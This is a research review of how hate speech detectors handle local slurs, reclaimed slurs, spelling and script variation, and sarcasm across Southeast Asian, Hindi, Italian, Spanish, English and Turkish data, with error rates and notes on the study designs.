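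The machine-written slur cases are also the less trustworthy of the two sets. SeaLLM, an open model, readily flagged machine-written Tagalog cases, including 41% of the neutral statements about protected groups. Among these Tagalog cases, it caught at least 88% of every other kind of hate but only 61% of the slur cases. In Indonesian, it caught at least 83% of every other kind and 42% of the slur cases. The model may not have learned the slurs, but some of the sentences may also contain no recognisable slur, in which case some of the "misses" in the table are correct decisions.

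The checked slur cases have better labels, but there are very few of them. The published percentages imply 12 in Tagalog and nine in Vietnamese, so o3-mini's 33% in Vietnamese means three out of nine. Thai has the most because annotators reviewed 96 Thai slur cases before filtering, so DeepSeek's 15% in Thai is the strongest evidence of a real gap. On other checked Thai cases, DeepSeek caught 43% of implicit insults and 72% of dehumanising statements.

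Because the groups were chosen locally, the tests included people living with HIV, a group that HateCheck does not cover. On the machine-written cases, the models' F1 averaged 0.52 for this group, compared with between 0.70 and 0.78 for religion and ethnicity.

### Four languages of Singapore

Ng and colleagues built their suite for Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. They used ChatGPT and Google Translate to draft most of the Singlish, Malay and Tamil templates, and bilingual translators then corrected or replaced them. The Mandarin templates came from Multilingual HateCheck. The suite has 28 tests in Singlish, 26 in Mandarin and 21 each in Malay and Tamil.

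They fine-tuned five models, all from 2023 or earlier, separately on two training sets. One had only English posts, and the other added posts in Mandarin and Malay. Neither had any Tamil. The next table gives the five models' average results on the suite, in per cent.

| | Hateful cases caught, English training | Hateful cases caught, multilingual training | Harmless cases flagged, English training | Harmless cases flagged, multilingual training |
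|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 27.7 | 45.5 | 4.8 | 15.8 |
| Malay | 8.7 | 50.2 | 0.9 | 29.5 |
| Mandarin | 6.0 | 63.6 | 0.4 | 37.6 |
| Tamil | 0.8 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

Held-out scores gave little indication of this. After multilingual training, mBERT (a small encoder from 2018) had an F1 of 0.753 on held-out posts in English and 0.781 in Mandarin. On the test suite, it detected 20.6% of the hateful cases in Singlish and 41.8% in Mandarin. LLaMA2, with a held-out F1 of 0.728 in English, detected none of the hateful cases in Tamil.

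Ng and colleagues also ran the detectors on the original English HateCheck for comparison with the local versions. Average macro F1 was similar, at 0.535 in English and 0.507 in Singlish, but the score on neutral statements about protected groups was 0.799 in English and 0.598 in Singlish. The Singlish suite differs in both the groups it names and its phrasing, so it is unclear how much each contributed to this gap.

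*SEAHateCheck* tested 12 models on the Singapore cases. Of the four languages, o3-mini scored highest in Tamil, with an F1 of 86.0, but it caught only a quarter of the Tamil slur cases, apparently two out of eight.

### Hindi in two scripts

Hindi is normally written in Devanagari, but people often type it in Roman letters or switch to English mid-sentence. Das and colleagues found that a single hateful tweet could contain English, Hindi in Roman letters and a Devanagari hashtag. They used the United Nations definition of hate speech, which is somewhat broader than HateCheck's because it includes any pejorative or discriminatory language that refers to a person's identity.

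Their suite has 5,884 handwritten cases covering ten groups, including Dalits, Muslims, Hindus and Bangladeshis. They took 28 tests from HateCheck, dropping one as unrealistic for Hindi, and added six new tests with 1,130 cases. They tried three detectors from 2021. Two were versions of mBERT, one fine-tuned on Hindi tweets from the HASOC competition and the other on Hindi tweets from the CONSTRAINT competition. The third was Perspective, as of December 2021. The table shows the percentage of hateful cases each detector caught.

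| How the hateful case is written | mBERT (HASOC) | mBERT (CONSTRAINT) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Hindi, 28 original tests | 69.1 | 53.5 | 69.7 |
| Hindi in Roman letters | 0.0 | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Roman letters, slur in Devanagari | 0.0 | 58.8 | 9.4 |
| Devanagari, slur in Roman letters | 32.5 | 34.4 | 19.4 |
| English in Devanagari | 12.6 | 1.1 | 23.7 |
| English mixed with Hindi in Devanagari | 49.3 | 46.7 | 66.0 |
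| English mixed with Hindi in Roman letters | 5.0 | 65.0 | 46.3 |

The two versions of mBERT began as the same model, so the large gap between them on Roman letters must come from the fine-tuning. The HASOC version missed all 310 cases of Hindi in Roman letters. It also wrongly flagged two thirds of the harmless cases in ordinary Hindi, so the misses did not come from a general tendency to under-flag.

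All six new tests contain only hateful cases, so the CONSTRAINT version's 59.0% may partly reflect indiscriminate flagging. Testing it on harmless sentences in the same scripts would show whether it does.

The three detectors also missed most of the cases that used slurs in ordinary Hindi, catching 36.5%, 34.5% and 31.8% of them. They caught 77.5%, 65.0% and 90.0% of the hate expressed with profanity, perhaps because general swear words appear in many more training posts than a slur for one group does.

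### Why a detector misses a local word

The first possible cause is that the word was rare or absent in training. The Singapore experiment supports this for whole languages, since adding Malay and Mandarin posts helped much more in those two languages than in Tamil. However, the detectors also began to flag far more harmless cases, which offset part of the gain. In Malay, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless cases rose only from 54% to 60%.

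*SEAHateCheck* reports similar evidence from Tagalog. After a newer version of SEA-LION was fine-tuned on labelled posts, including 5,000 Tagalog election tweets, its score on the tested Tagalog slurs rose from 25% to 100%. However, its accuracy on counter speech that quotes hate fell from 41% to 7%, so the improvement on slurs came partly from the model flagging posts more readily. The explanation remains conjecture for single words because none of the three studies counted how often each slur occurred in the training posts.

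A model may miss a slur that occurred in its training data if its tokenizer splits the word into fragments. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tokenizers usually keep common words whole and split rare ones into fragments that also occur in unrelated words. If those fragments seldom appeared together in training, the model is unlikely to associate the combination with contempt. Applying this explanation to these test suites is conjecture, since none of the studies examined how the tokenizers split the slurs.

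Misspelt words partly test the tokenizer's effect, because changing a letter often changes how the tokenizer splits a word. Perspective caught 71.2% of plain Hindi statements of hatred but only 43.5% of hateful cases with two neighbouring letters swapped. The HASOC version of mBERT caught 73.5% of both, but a detector that flags most Devanagari text would catch similar shares regardless of spelling. A misspelt word is also rarer than the correct one, so these results cannot separate the tokenizer's effect from that of scarce training data. A better experiment would compare slurs that are equally common in the training data but split into different numbers of tokens.

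Variation in spelling and script has the strongest support of the four causes because of the Hindi results. The Singapore suite adds evidence from Mandarin, where people disguise words by using characters that sound alike, splitting characters into their parts or writing in pinyin (Roman letters). Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on the multilingual set, caught 92.9% of hateful Mandarin cases overall, but 68.3% of those with sound-alike characters, 69.9% of those with split characters and 79.5% of those with pinyin.

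Translation can also change a word's force before a detector classifies it, if a system first translates posts into English or if its training posts are translations. The three studies show such changes only in the drafting of test cases. Besides the Thai slurs that were too mild, Tagalog annotators reported translations whose tone altered the sentiment of the original. Translation can also make a phrase harsher. Malay has no direct equivalent of one common English swear word, so the Singapore translators replaced an instruction to "f*** off forever" with one that means "die forever". It is plausible that detectors miss slurs because translation has softened them, but these studies did not measure this.

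### Testing one slur from start to finish

Suppose a platform in the Philippines wants to know whether its detector recognises a Tagalog slur for a religious minority, written here as [slur]. The numbers below are invented.

Before any model drafts anything, the team asks speakers of different ages and regions, including members of the minority, to list insulting names for the group. Each person works alone and notes how people spell each name, whether it has a harmless meaning and whether it tends to appear in sentences mixed with English. The team then picks a slur that most speakers listed and that has two common spellings.

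The speakers then write 20 hateful sentences in which the slur itself expresses the contempt, such as one meaning "The [slur]s are at it again". Each sentence has three versions that differ only in the slur: a better-known slur for the same minority, the new slur in its usual spelling, and the new slur in its other spelling. They also write 20 harmless sentences that contain the new slur, such as "A man on the bus called my sister a [slur], and she reported him".

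Next, three other speakers label all 80 sentences in random order, without seeing the intended labels. They agree on every version of 18 hateful sentences and on 18 of the harmless ones. The team drops the rest from the scoring but keeps a record of them, because a sentence that offends people in Davao but not in Manila may reflect a regional difference in what the slur means.

| Version | Correct label | Flagged by the detector |
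|---|---|---|
| Better-known slur | Hateful | 17 of 18 |
| New slur, usual spelling | Hateful | 7 of 18 |
| New slur, other spelling | Hateful | 3 of 18 |
| New slur in a harmless sentence | Non-hateful | 1 of 18 |

The detector flags 17 of these sentences when they contain the better-known slur, so the problem is the new word, which it does not recognise. It does even worse with the second spelling. The single false alarm is not evidence of accuracy, because a detector that does not recognise a word will rarely flag harmless posts containing it. Once the platform has added training posts with the slur, it should run all four versions again. If the detector then flags 17 of 18 in every row, it has learned to recognise the word but not to distinguish using it from reporting it.

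### Blind spots in tests that language models draft

If the model that drafts the test cases learned from text similar to the detector's training data, it may leave out the same slurs that the detector would miss. Safety training can also limit the tests, because many models refuse to write hateful sentences. *SEAHateCheck* chose SEA-LION over another model because it refused less often, but acknowledges that the remaining refusals may have skewed the cases.

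Annotators can reject a sentence that sounds wrong, but they can't restore a slur that no draft contained. The strict rule for keeping cases may also remove genuine local usage. Annotators saw 28 Tagalog slur cases, and only about 12 were kept. Some of the rejected cases were probably bad sentences, but others may have used slurs whose force varies between speakers. The annotators were mostly students in their early twenties, who may not know the insults that older or rural people use.

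It is unclear from the scores how serious the problem is. In all four languages, o3-mini's F1 was between 2.7 and 7.8 points lower on the cases SEA-LION wrote than on the checked cases. This could be because SEA-LION's cases went beyond what other models had already learned, but it could also be because more of the machine-written cases have wrong labels.

The main, checked part of *SEAHateCheck* is less likely to miss local slurs than local phrasing, because local experts supplied the slurs, while the sentences around them began as English templates and machine translations. A team could measure what is missing by asking speakers to list slurs and typical insults before they see any drafts, then counting how many appear in the finished suite.

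## Slurs and swear words used without hate

A detector that has learned to recognise a slur may flag everyone who writes it, including members of the group it insults. Multilingual HateCheck cannot reveal this error because it omits reclaimed slurs. In MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition, 19 teams tried to recognise reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in Italian, Spanish and English posts. The best English system had an F1 of 0.93 on posts without reclaimed slurs, but it missed 37 of the 59 posts with them.

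### Swear words read through English

Ordinary swearing can cause a similar error. Italian and Spanish speakers vent anger or surprise with exclamations built on a vulgar word for a prostitute, much as English speakers say "damn". In *Exposing the Limits of Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection*, Nozza (2021) studied models trained to detect hate speech in one language and tested on posts in another, using English, Italian and Spanish posts about immigrants and women. Nozza estimated how much each word contributed to the models' decisions and found that the models treated harmless taboo interjections as signs of hate.

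The likely mechanism is the same one that makes zero-shot transfer possible. A multilingual encoder represents words as lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar numbers even across languages. Training on an English insult therefore also changes how the model treats its Italian counterpart. If the English word usually appears in attacks on women, the model associates the Italian word with such attacks too. Its training data contains no labelled Italian exclamations that would correct this.

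Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026) later found a related effect within a single language. In *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, they built a classifier for reclaimed slurs in Italian tweets. In one version, they added to each tweet the three most similar posts from a 2023 Italian collection on hatred of LGBTQ+ people. The classifier then recognised 97 of the 139 reclaimed tweets in the test set, down from 113. They attribute the drop to the many hostile uses of slurs in the collection. For a tweet saying that trans people are human beings and not an ideology, the closest matches tended to be attacks on trans people.

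There is only indirect evidence on whether newer models still misread swearing. Edman and colleagues' Qwen model handled the non-hateful cases almost perfectly, and these include swearing that attacks nobody, but it may have passed them because it flagged very little as hateful.

### What MultiPRIDE measures

MultiPRIDE was part of EVALITA 2026, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes its dataset of 4,983 posts from 2020 to 2022. The Italian and Spanish posts are tweets, and the English ones are from Twitter and Reddit. The organisers searched for slurs and other words linked to LGBTQ+ people, then, to raise the share of reclaimed uses, kept posts that also contained terms such as "pride" or "rainbow".

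Five native speakers judged whether each post used its LGBTQ+ terms "in a reclaimed way", and the majority decided its label. The organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+. They gave teams 60% of the posts for training and ranked the teams by macro F1 on the other 40%.

For each language, the next table describes the data and the best system that used only the text of the posts. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators. It is 1 when they always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

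| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Share reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Macro F1 if every answer is "not reclaimed" | 0.447 | 0.459 | 0.478 |
| Best macro F1 | 0.898 | 0.778 | 0.642 |
| Best system: F1, not reclaimed | 0.963 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Best system: F1, reclaimed | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.349 |
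| Best system: reclaimed test posts recognised | 110 of 139 | 52 of 88 | 22 of 59 |

F1 on posts that are not reclaimed hardly differs between the languages, so nearly all of the gap in macro F1 comes from the reclaimed posts. The best English system also wrongly labelled 45 posts as reclaimed, two thirds of all the posts it gave that label.

These scores do not directly measure how often a hate speech detector flags harmless posts. *NetGuardAI at MultiPRIDE* (Le Pollotec, Apostol and Truică, 2026) treats "not reclaimed" as equivalent to hate, but Crescenzi and colleagues point out that this class also contains neutral discussion and arguments about rights. A platform that removed everything in the class would remove posts defending trans people. It could more sensibly use such a classifier to review posts that a hate speech detector has already flagged, and release those with reclaimed slurs.

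Training on examples of reclaimed slurs can also improve the detector. The English posts come from a collection that Zsisku, Zubiaga and Dubossarsky published in 2024. According to *UniBO-FICLIT at MultiPRIDE* (Casazza, 2026), they used it to fine-tune an encoder already trained to detect hate speech, which significantly reduced its false positives.

### Why Italian looked easy

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that Italian scores were higher partly because the annotators agreed more often and the training set had more reclaimed examples. Another reason is that single words gave away many of the labels. The organisers counted how often each word occurred in reclaimed and other test posts:

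| Word in the test posts | Reclaimed | Not reclaimed |
|---|---|---|
| Italian: "trans" | 5 | 451 |
| Italian: "fr\*cio" and its plural | 43 | 105 |
| Italian: the same slur with two letters swapped | 32 | 0 |
| Italian: the feminine form of the slur | 12 | 3 |
| Spanish: "m\*ricón" and its plural | 38 | 97 |
| English: "f\*ggot" and its plural | 48 | 422 |

"Trans" is not a slur, but it was one of the search terms. A rule that labels every Italian post containing "trans" as not reclaimed, and every other post as reclaimed, would correctly label 134 of the 139 reclaimed posts and 451 of the 586 others. Its macro F1 would be about 0.76, close to the best Spanish score, even though it cannot tell a reclaimed slur from a hostile one. The respelled slur marks pride in the community, so it also predicts the label.

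This helps explain how a simple method came second in Italian. Crescenzi and colleagues counted words and short sequences of letters, weighted them by rarity, and fed them to a logistic regression. On the official test, it had a macro F1 of 0.896, ahead of most fine-tuned encoders, and recognised 113 of the 139 reclaimed tweets. On their own validation tweets, it had scored 0.957 and recognised 40 of 42. The validation set had so few reclaimed tweets that a handful could change the score considerably.

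In English, 48 of the 59 reclaimed test posts contain the same slur, so the English score mostly reflects how systems handle that one word. Ferrando and colleagues published the counts for each word but not each system's results by word, so it is unclear how well any system handled the ordinary spelling of the Italian slur.

### Equal scores with different errors

Two systems scored almost the same in Spanish. One, from *AVAHI at MultiPRIDE* (Alcántara, Garcia-Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that newer ones have since overtaken. The prompt included similar labelled posts and notes on any known reclaimed terms. The other was the second run from *I2C At MultiPRIDE* (Vázquez-Ramos, Mata-Vázquez and Pachón-Álvarez, 2026), a paper that compares a fine-tuned encoder with a small generative model.

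| Spanish, text only | Alcántara and colleagues | Vázquez-Ramos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| Reclaimed posts recognised, of 88 | 80 | 38 |
| Other posts labelled reclaimed, of 497 | 116 | 27 |

If a platform used these systems to release wrongly flagged posts, Claude would release more than twice as many posts with reclaimed slurs and over four times as many of the other posts. The labels do not separate hateful posts from neutral ones, so it is unclear how many of those 116 posts are attacks.

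Claude also produced the best English result. Its average stated confidence in its English decisions was 0.892, close to its accuracy of 88%. Both figures mostly reflect the majority class. Always answering "not reclaimed" would have been 91% accurate, and only 22 of the 67 posts that Claude called reclaimed had that label.

None of the teams tested a larger commercial model, so these results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Small models given only instructions did badly. Crescenzi and colleagues asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge 218 Italian tweets, and it labelled 216 as reclaimed.

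### A separate threshold for each language

Most classifiers give each post a score between 0 and 1 and then apply a threshold, usually 0.5. In a two-class model, the score for "reclaimed" is

Score = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁))

where z₁ and z₀ are the model's raw outputs for "reclaimed" and "not reclaimed". HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2026), in *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride*, trained one encoder on all three languages, then picked the threshold for each language that gave the highest macro F1 on validation posts. The thresholds were 0.58 for English, 0.50 for Spanish and 0.42 for Italian. A post with a score of 0.45 would therefore count as reclaimed in Italian but not in English.

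The paper reports that using a separate threshold for each language raised F1 by 2 to 5 percentage points without retraining. The Spanish threshold is about the same as the default, so any gain must have come mainly from the other two languages. The official results do not confirm the gain, because they cover only runs 1 and 2, and the new thresholds were used in runs 3 and 4. The paper describes all four runs, but the competition allowed only two per team. In English, the two ranked runs came last, with macro F1 scores of 0.397 and 0.455, lower than a system that always answers "not reclaimed".

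HB and colleagues attribute the different thresholds to how speakers of each language reclaim slurs. Their training method suggests a simpler explanation. Each training batch had three non-reclaimed posts for every reclaimed one, and an error on a reclaimed post counted almost three times as much (weights of about 1.00 and 0.35). Together, these gave the two classes nearly equal influence, as if half of all posts were reclaimed. In English the true share is 9%, so a model trained this way will tend to label too many English posts as reclaimed, and a higher threshold partly corrects this. The thresholds also rank in the order this explanation predicts, with the highest for the language with the fewest reclaimed posts, though three languages are weak evidence.

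The team also examined 60 errors. In English, the system labelled sarcastic attacks, such as "Does this mean I can start calling you a [slur]?", and debates about whether people can reclaim a slur as reclaimed uses. In Italian, it missed affectionate uses within the community that had no explicit words of pride, such as one meaning "we [slur] working women". Sarcasm is unlikely to account for most of the English errors, because the team's first official run labelled 336 of the 626 non-reclaimed English posts as reclaimed, which suggests a much more general tendency to apply that label.

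Changing a threshold cannot fix errors like these if the classifier rates a sarcastic attack as less hateful than a sincere post in the same language. Any threshold that lets the sincere post through will also let the attack through.

A threshold chosen to maximise F1 can still produce opposite errors in different languages. In *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026) searched between 0.1 and 0.9 for the threshold with the best F1 on validation posts. On the Spanish test posts, their system recognised 77 of the 88 posts with reclaimed slurs but wrongly labelled 132 other posts as reclaimed. In English, it recognised only 19 of 59. Its English macro F1 of 0.62 is the average of 0.93 for posts that were not reclaimed and 0.31 for reclaimed ones.

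### Author biographies as evidence

Whether a slur is reclaimed often depends on who is using it, so MultiPRIDE had a second task in which systems could also use the author's profile biography. A biography may contain pronouns, a rainbow flag or a description such as "queer". Biographies were available for most Italian and Spanish authors but for none of the English ones. Most teams added the biography to the end of the tweet and trained the model on the combined text.

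Adding author biographies lowered macro F1 in 15 of the 24 runs that can be compared with and without them, and the largest gain was about 0.03. Ferrando and colleagues had expected biographies to help, because information about authors had clearly improved results in an earlier EVALITA competition on detecting opinions. The best Italian system with biographies scored 0.902, against 0.898 for the best without, and both made 44 errors on the 725 test posts. In Spanish, the best score was 0.778 without biographies and 0.738 with them.

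The system of Le Pollotec and colleagues had the largest drop. In Spanish it recognised 64 of the 88 reclaimed posts from the text alone, but only three when it also had the biographies. Its F1 on the other posts rose from 0.833 to 0.920, and its accuracy rose from 75% to 85%, because it now labelled almost nothing as reclaimed. Macro F1 fell from 0.648 to 0.493, so it did reveal this failure. The team blames generic biographies such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", which contain no information about group membership and dilute the evidence in the tweet.

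Biographies also had mixed effects on Claude. In Italian, they led Alcántara and colleagues' system to label 21 more posts as reclaimed; correct labels rose by 11 and wrong ones by 10. In Spanish, it labelled four more posts as reclaimed but correctly identified one fewer reclaimed post.

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to separate evidence about the author from evidence in the tweet. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to predict from each tweet and biography whether the author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community. It labelled about 40% of authors in each language as members. They trained one encoder to reproduce these predictions and another to recognise reclaimed slurs, then combined the two using a learned weighting for how much each counted in a given post.

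On validation posts, the combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a single encoder that read the same text. Neither difference was statistically significant. In one of its serious errors, the combined system labelled an Italian tweet as reclaimed when its author had used slurs for gay people and hoped the coronavirus would "clean up" among them. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that evidence about the author may have outweighed the plainly hostile text, although they could not establish the cause.

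No team had verified information about speakers' identities, and short biographies often leave them out, so these experiments do not show that identity is irrelevant. A fairer test would use speakers who agreed to state their identity and compare results with and without that information.

### Can readers judge reclamation from the text?

The strong Italian results suggest that text is often enough to recognise reclaimed slurs. Crescenzi and colleagues conclude that reclaimed language in Italian social media relies heavily on explicit wording. But the organisers selected posts containing words such as "pride", and they acknowledge that this may favour systems that depend on surface cues. Reclaimed slurs in casual talk between friends, with no mention of pride or rights, are probably harder to recognise and less common in the data.

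Crescenzi and colleagues examined 20 of their system's errors and described four patterns covering 17 of them. Five tweets used reclaimed slurs in angry or ironic exchanges, and another five quoted slurs to criticise or mock hatred. Three were plain self-descriptions, such as "I am also a [slur]". The other four made sense only with the earlier messages in their conversations. One reads, "Are you scared you can no longer insult [slur]s and beat them up?"

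Casazza says the same question is difficult to classify without knowing whether its author is LGBTQ+. Even knowing that might not be enough. Casazza cites philosophers of language who argue that outsiders can sometimes reclaim a slur too, and that success depends on the speaker's attitude and how the audience takes it. On this view, reclamation is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no label fits it poorly.

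The labels support this concern. Crescenzi and colleagues say their system missed a reclaimed use in the tweet with "I am also a [slur]". Casazza says his system wrongly labelled what appears to be the same tweet as reclaimed, so at least one of the papers must have its official label wrong. In English, one of the organisers' examples of reclamation is from somebody who says they use "tr\*nny" only when working on cars, as short for "transmission", and that trans people are too fabulous to abbreviate. The post is friendly, but it uses a homonym of the slur rather than reclaiming the slur itself.

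Annotator agreement in English was low (alpha of 0.16), so some of the systems' apparent errors are probably posts on which the annotators were split. Majority voting hides these splits, because a post with three votes out of five gets the same label as one with five. Publishing the votes would let researchers score unanimous and disputed posts separately. The low English score would mostly reflect disagreement about labels if a system did well on the unanimous posts, but would reflect the system's own errors if it did badly on them too.

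### The privacy cost of guessing identity

Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge that automatic user profiling raises problems of privacy, consent, stereotyping and misclassification. They say their labels capture signs of affiliation or solidarity in the text and do not establish anyone's identity. They used the labels only for training and reported no results for individual users. However, they asked DeepSeek directly whether the user was part of the LGBT community, based on writing style, the biography and anything else the model considered relevant.

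A platform using this method would have to make such a guess about everyone whose post it checked. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A leaked list of guesses could endanger people who have not come out, whether or not the guesses were right. The method would also protect these people least, because their biographies are unlikely to mention their orientation. Hostile users could avoid moderation by adding a rainbow flag to their own biographies.

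MultiPRIDE gives platforms little reason to accept these drawbacks, because the biographies lowered scores more often than they raised them. Earlier messages in a conversation may provide better context. They can show whether someone is quoting an insult, answering one or joking with friends, without the platform having to guess anyone's sexual orientation. The MultiPRIDE data does not include those messages, so the competition could not test whether they help.

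## Sarcasm in Turkish and Bangla

Like reclaimed slurs, sarcasm is hard to classify because the words alone do not show what the author means. A Turkish post can call refugees brothers and mean that they should leave, while a joke about who rules the world can mock a conspiracy theory about Jews. *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) tested six detectors on hateful and harmless sarcasm from Turkish forums. Fine-tuned encoders missed most of the sarcastic hate. GPT-4.1, given only instructions, caught most of it but also flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm.

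### Separating sarcasm from new data

Detectors often do worse on posts from a new collection, whether or not the posts are sarcastic. In *Hate Speech and Offensive Language Detection in Bengali*, Das, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained XLM-RoBERTa on an earlier Bengali collection to separate hateful or offensive posts from the rest. Its macro F1 was 0.894 on held-out posts from that collection but 0.646 on tweets they had collected themselves. They also read 50 posts that their own models had misclassified and described five kinds of error, one of which was sarcastic posts with emojis. They had not labelled their tweets for sarcasm, so they could not measure how much it contributed to the errors.

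Metin and Keküllüoğlu solved this problem by giving every post two labels, one for hate and one for sarcasm. Between April and June 2026, they collected 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish forum where users write short entries under a shared title. The entries concern Greeks, Jews and Israelis, or immigrants and refugees. To find enough hate, they chose titles likely to attract hostility. They left out entries that attacked only a particular person.

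| | Not sarcastic | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | 124 entries. Example: on Turkish and Greek soldiers swearing at each other, "Trash talk like this is better than actually fighting" | 107 entries. Example: on whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world, "Minibus drivers and taxi drivers rule the world" |
| Hateful | 154 entries. Example: a demand that Afghans and Pakistanis get out of the country | 94 entries. Example: on Syrians at an Istanbul beach, "shouldn't they enjoy the beach a little bit?" |

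The entries in the left-hand column contain no sarcasm, so they show how well a detector performs on a new forum with new titles and new annotators. The sarcastic entries in the right-hand column come from the same forum and have the same annotators, so a further drop in performance there suggests that sarcasm is the cause. The harmless sarcastic entries show whether a detector flags every sarcastic remark about these groups.

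The sarcastic entries may also differ from the literal ones in length, topic or target group, so the comparison is less strict than one between minimal pairs. To rule out the effect of these differences, someone would have to rewrite each sarcastic entry as a literal statement with the same meaning and test both versions.

Three native speakers, including both researchers, labelled the entries independently. They marked an entry as sarcastic if its intended meaning reversed or distorted its literal meaning. They judged a sarcastic entry hateful if its intended meaning demeaned a group, generalised negatively about it or called for its exclusion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.755 for hate and 0.659 for sarcasm, both higher than the best agreement in MultiPRIDE (0.60, in Italian). The annotators then discussed their disagreements and settled all but five, which they decided by majority vote.

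The alpha for hate covers all the entries, so it does not show whether the annotators disagreed more often about the sarcastic ones. If they did, some of the detectors' errors on sarcasm may be defensible readings. The annotators also treated mock politeness, mock approval and absurd exaggeration as possible signs of sarcasm but did not label them separately, so the results do not show which of them causes detectors to err most often.

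### Missed hate and flagged jokes

Metin and Keküllüoğlu fine-tuned two encoders, the Turkish BERTurk and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa. They trained each one separately on two Turkish collections, SU-HS and Mayda and colleagues' 2021 tweet collection, both of which cover the groups in the test. They trained each of the four combinations five times with different random seeds and averaged the results. They gave GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B a definition of hate speech in Turkish but no labelled examples.

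GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless literal entries and 55% of the harmless sarcastic ones, based on the precision and recall reported in the study. It caught 152 of the 154 hateful literal entries (a recall of 0.987). Its precision was 0.826, so it flagged 152 / 0.826 = 184 literal entries, including 32 of the 124 harmless ones. It caught 77 of the 94 hateful sarcastic entries (a recall of 0.819). Its precision was 0.566, so it flagged 136 sarcastic entries, including 59 of the 107 harmless ones.

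The same calculation gives the false positive rates (FPR) for the other detectors. The encoders' rates are approximate because they come from averages over five training runs.

| Detector | F1, literal | F1, sarcastic | Recall, literal | Recall, sarcastic | FPR, literal | FPR, sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, SU-HS | 0.827 | 0.483 | 0.787 | 0.372 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| BERTurk, Mayda | 0.828 | 0.483 | 0.818 | 0.404 | 19.6% | 23.3% |
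| XLM-RoBERTa, SU-HS | 0.770 | 0.421 | 0.675 | 0.294 | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, Mayda | 0.740 | 0.390 | 0.655 | 0.317 | 13.9% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.899 | 0.670 | 0.987 | 0.819 | 25.8% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.846 | 0.620 | 0.981 | 0.755 | 41.9% | 59.8% |

The encoders' F1 on the hateful class fell from 0.740–0.828 on literal entries to 0.390–0.483 on sarcastic ones, and recall fell by more than half for all four. Most of these misses were not due to chance variation between training runs. Based on the majority decision of each encoder's five runs, all four encoders missed 41 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries, and all 20 trained models missed 23 entries.

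Many of the missed entries used mock praise or apparent approval, and others hinted at violence. This may be because the training posts mostly express hate openly, so the encoders learn to treat friendly words as a sign that a post is not hateful. Metin and Keküllüoğlu did not test this, but could by checking how much each word contributes to the encoders' decisions, as Nozza did for Italian and Spanish swear words.

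The two language models made the opposite error. Between them, they flagged 77 of the 107 harmless sarcastic entries, and both flagged the same 46. Many of these were political jokes or criticism. The models may detect contempt without identifying whether its target is the group, a politician or people who hate the group.

GPT-4.1 and the best encoder, BERTurk trained on SU-HS, made different errors, but GPT-4.1 was not much better at telling hateful sarcasm from harmless sarcasm. On sarcastic entries, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 0.63 and BERTurk had 0.61, while guessing would give 0.50. On literal entries, they had 0.86 and 0.82. GPT-4.1 mainly flags more sarcastic entries, whether hateful or harmless. Lowering BERTurk's threshold would therefore catch more sarcastic hate, but it would probably also produce about as many false alarms as GPT-4.1 does.

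XLM-RoBERTa trained on the Mayda tweets flagged 32% of the hateful sarcastic entries and 27% of the harmless ones, so it was little better than chance at telling them apart. This result does not fit neatly into either pattern.

The forum's titles may have inflated the false positive rates. The detectors read each entry together with its title, and some titles are hostile, such as one about an "invasion" of a beach by Syrians, so a detector could flag a harmless joke because of its title. Literal entries have titles too, so the titles could explain the rise from 26% to 55% only if the harmless sarcastic entries tended to have more hostile ones. Running the detectors without the titles would show how much they matter, though some jokes would then make no sense.

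### Comparing slices by recall and false positive rate

A larger share of hate in one slice changes precision, F1 and macro F1, but does not by itself change recall or the false positive rate, because each of those is computed within a single class.

In the Turkish test, 55% of the literal entries are hateful, compared with 47% of the sarcastic ones. A detector that flagged every entry would therefore have an F1 of 0.71 on the literal entries and 0.64 on the sarcastic ones. Llama-3.3-70B scored lower than this detector would on the sarcastic entries, with an F1 of 0.620. If GPT-4.1 had kept its recall and false positive rate from the literal entries, its F1 would still have fallen from 0.899 to about 0.866 on the sarcastic ones. Its actual F1 was 0.670, so most of the drop came from changes in its error rates.

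The effect is larger when the shares of hateful posts differ more. BERTurk trained on SU-HS had a precision of 0.704 on held-out posts from that collection and 0.871 on the literal forum entries, even though its false positive rate rose from about 11% to 14.5%. The published figures imply that only about 28% of the held-out posts were hateful, so for each hateful post the detector caught, there were many more non-hateful posts it could wrongly flag than on the forum.

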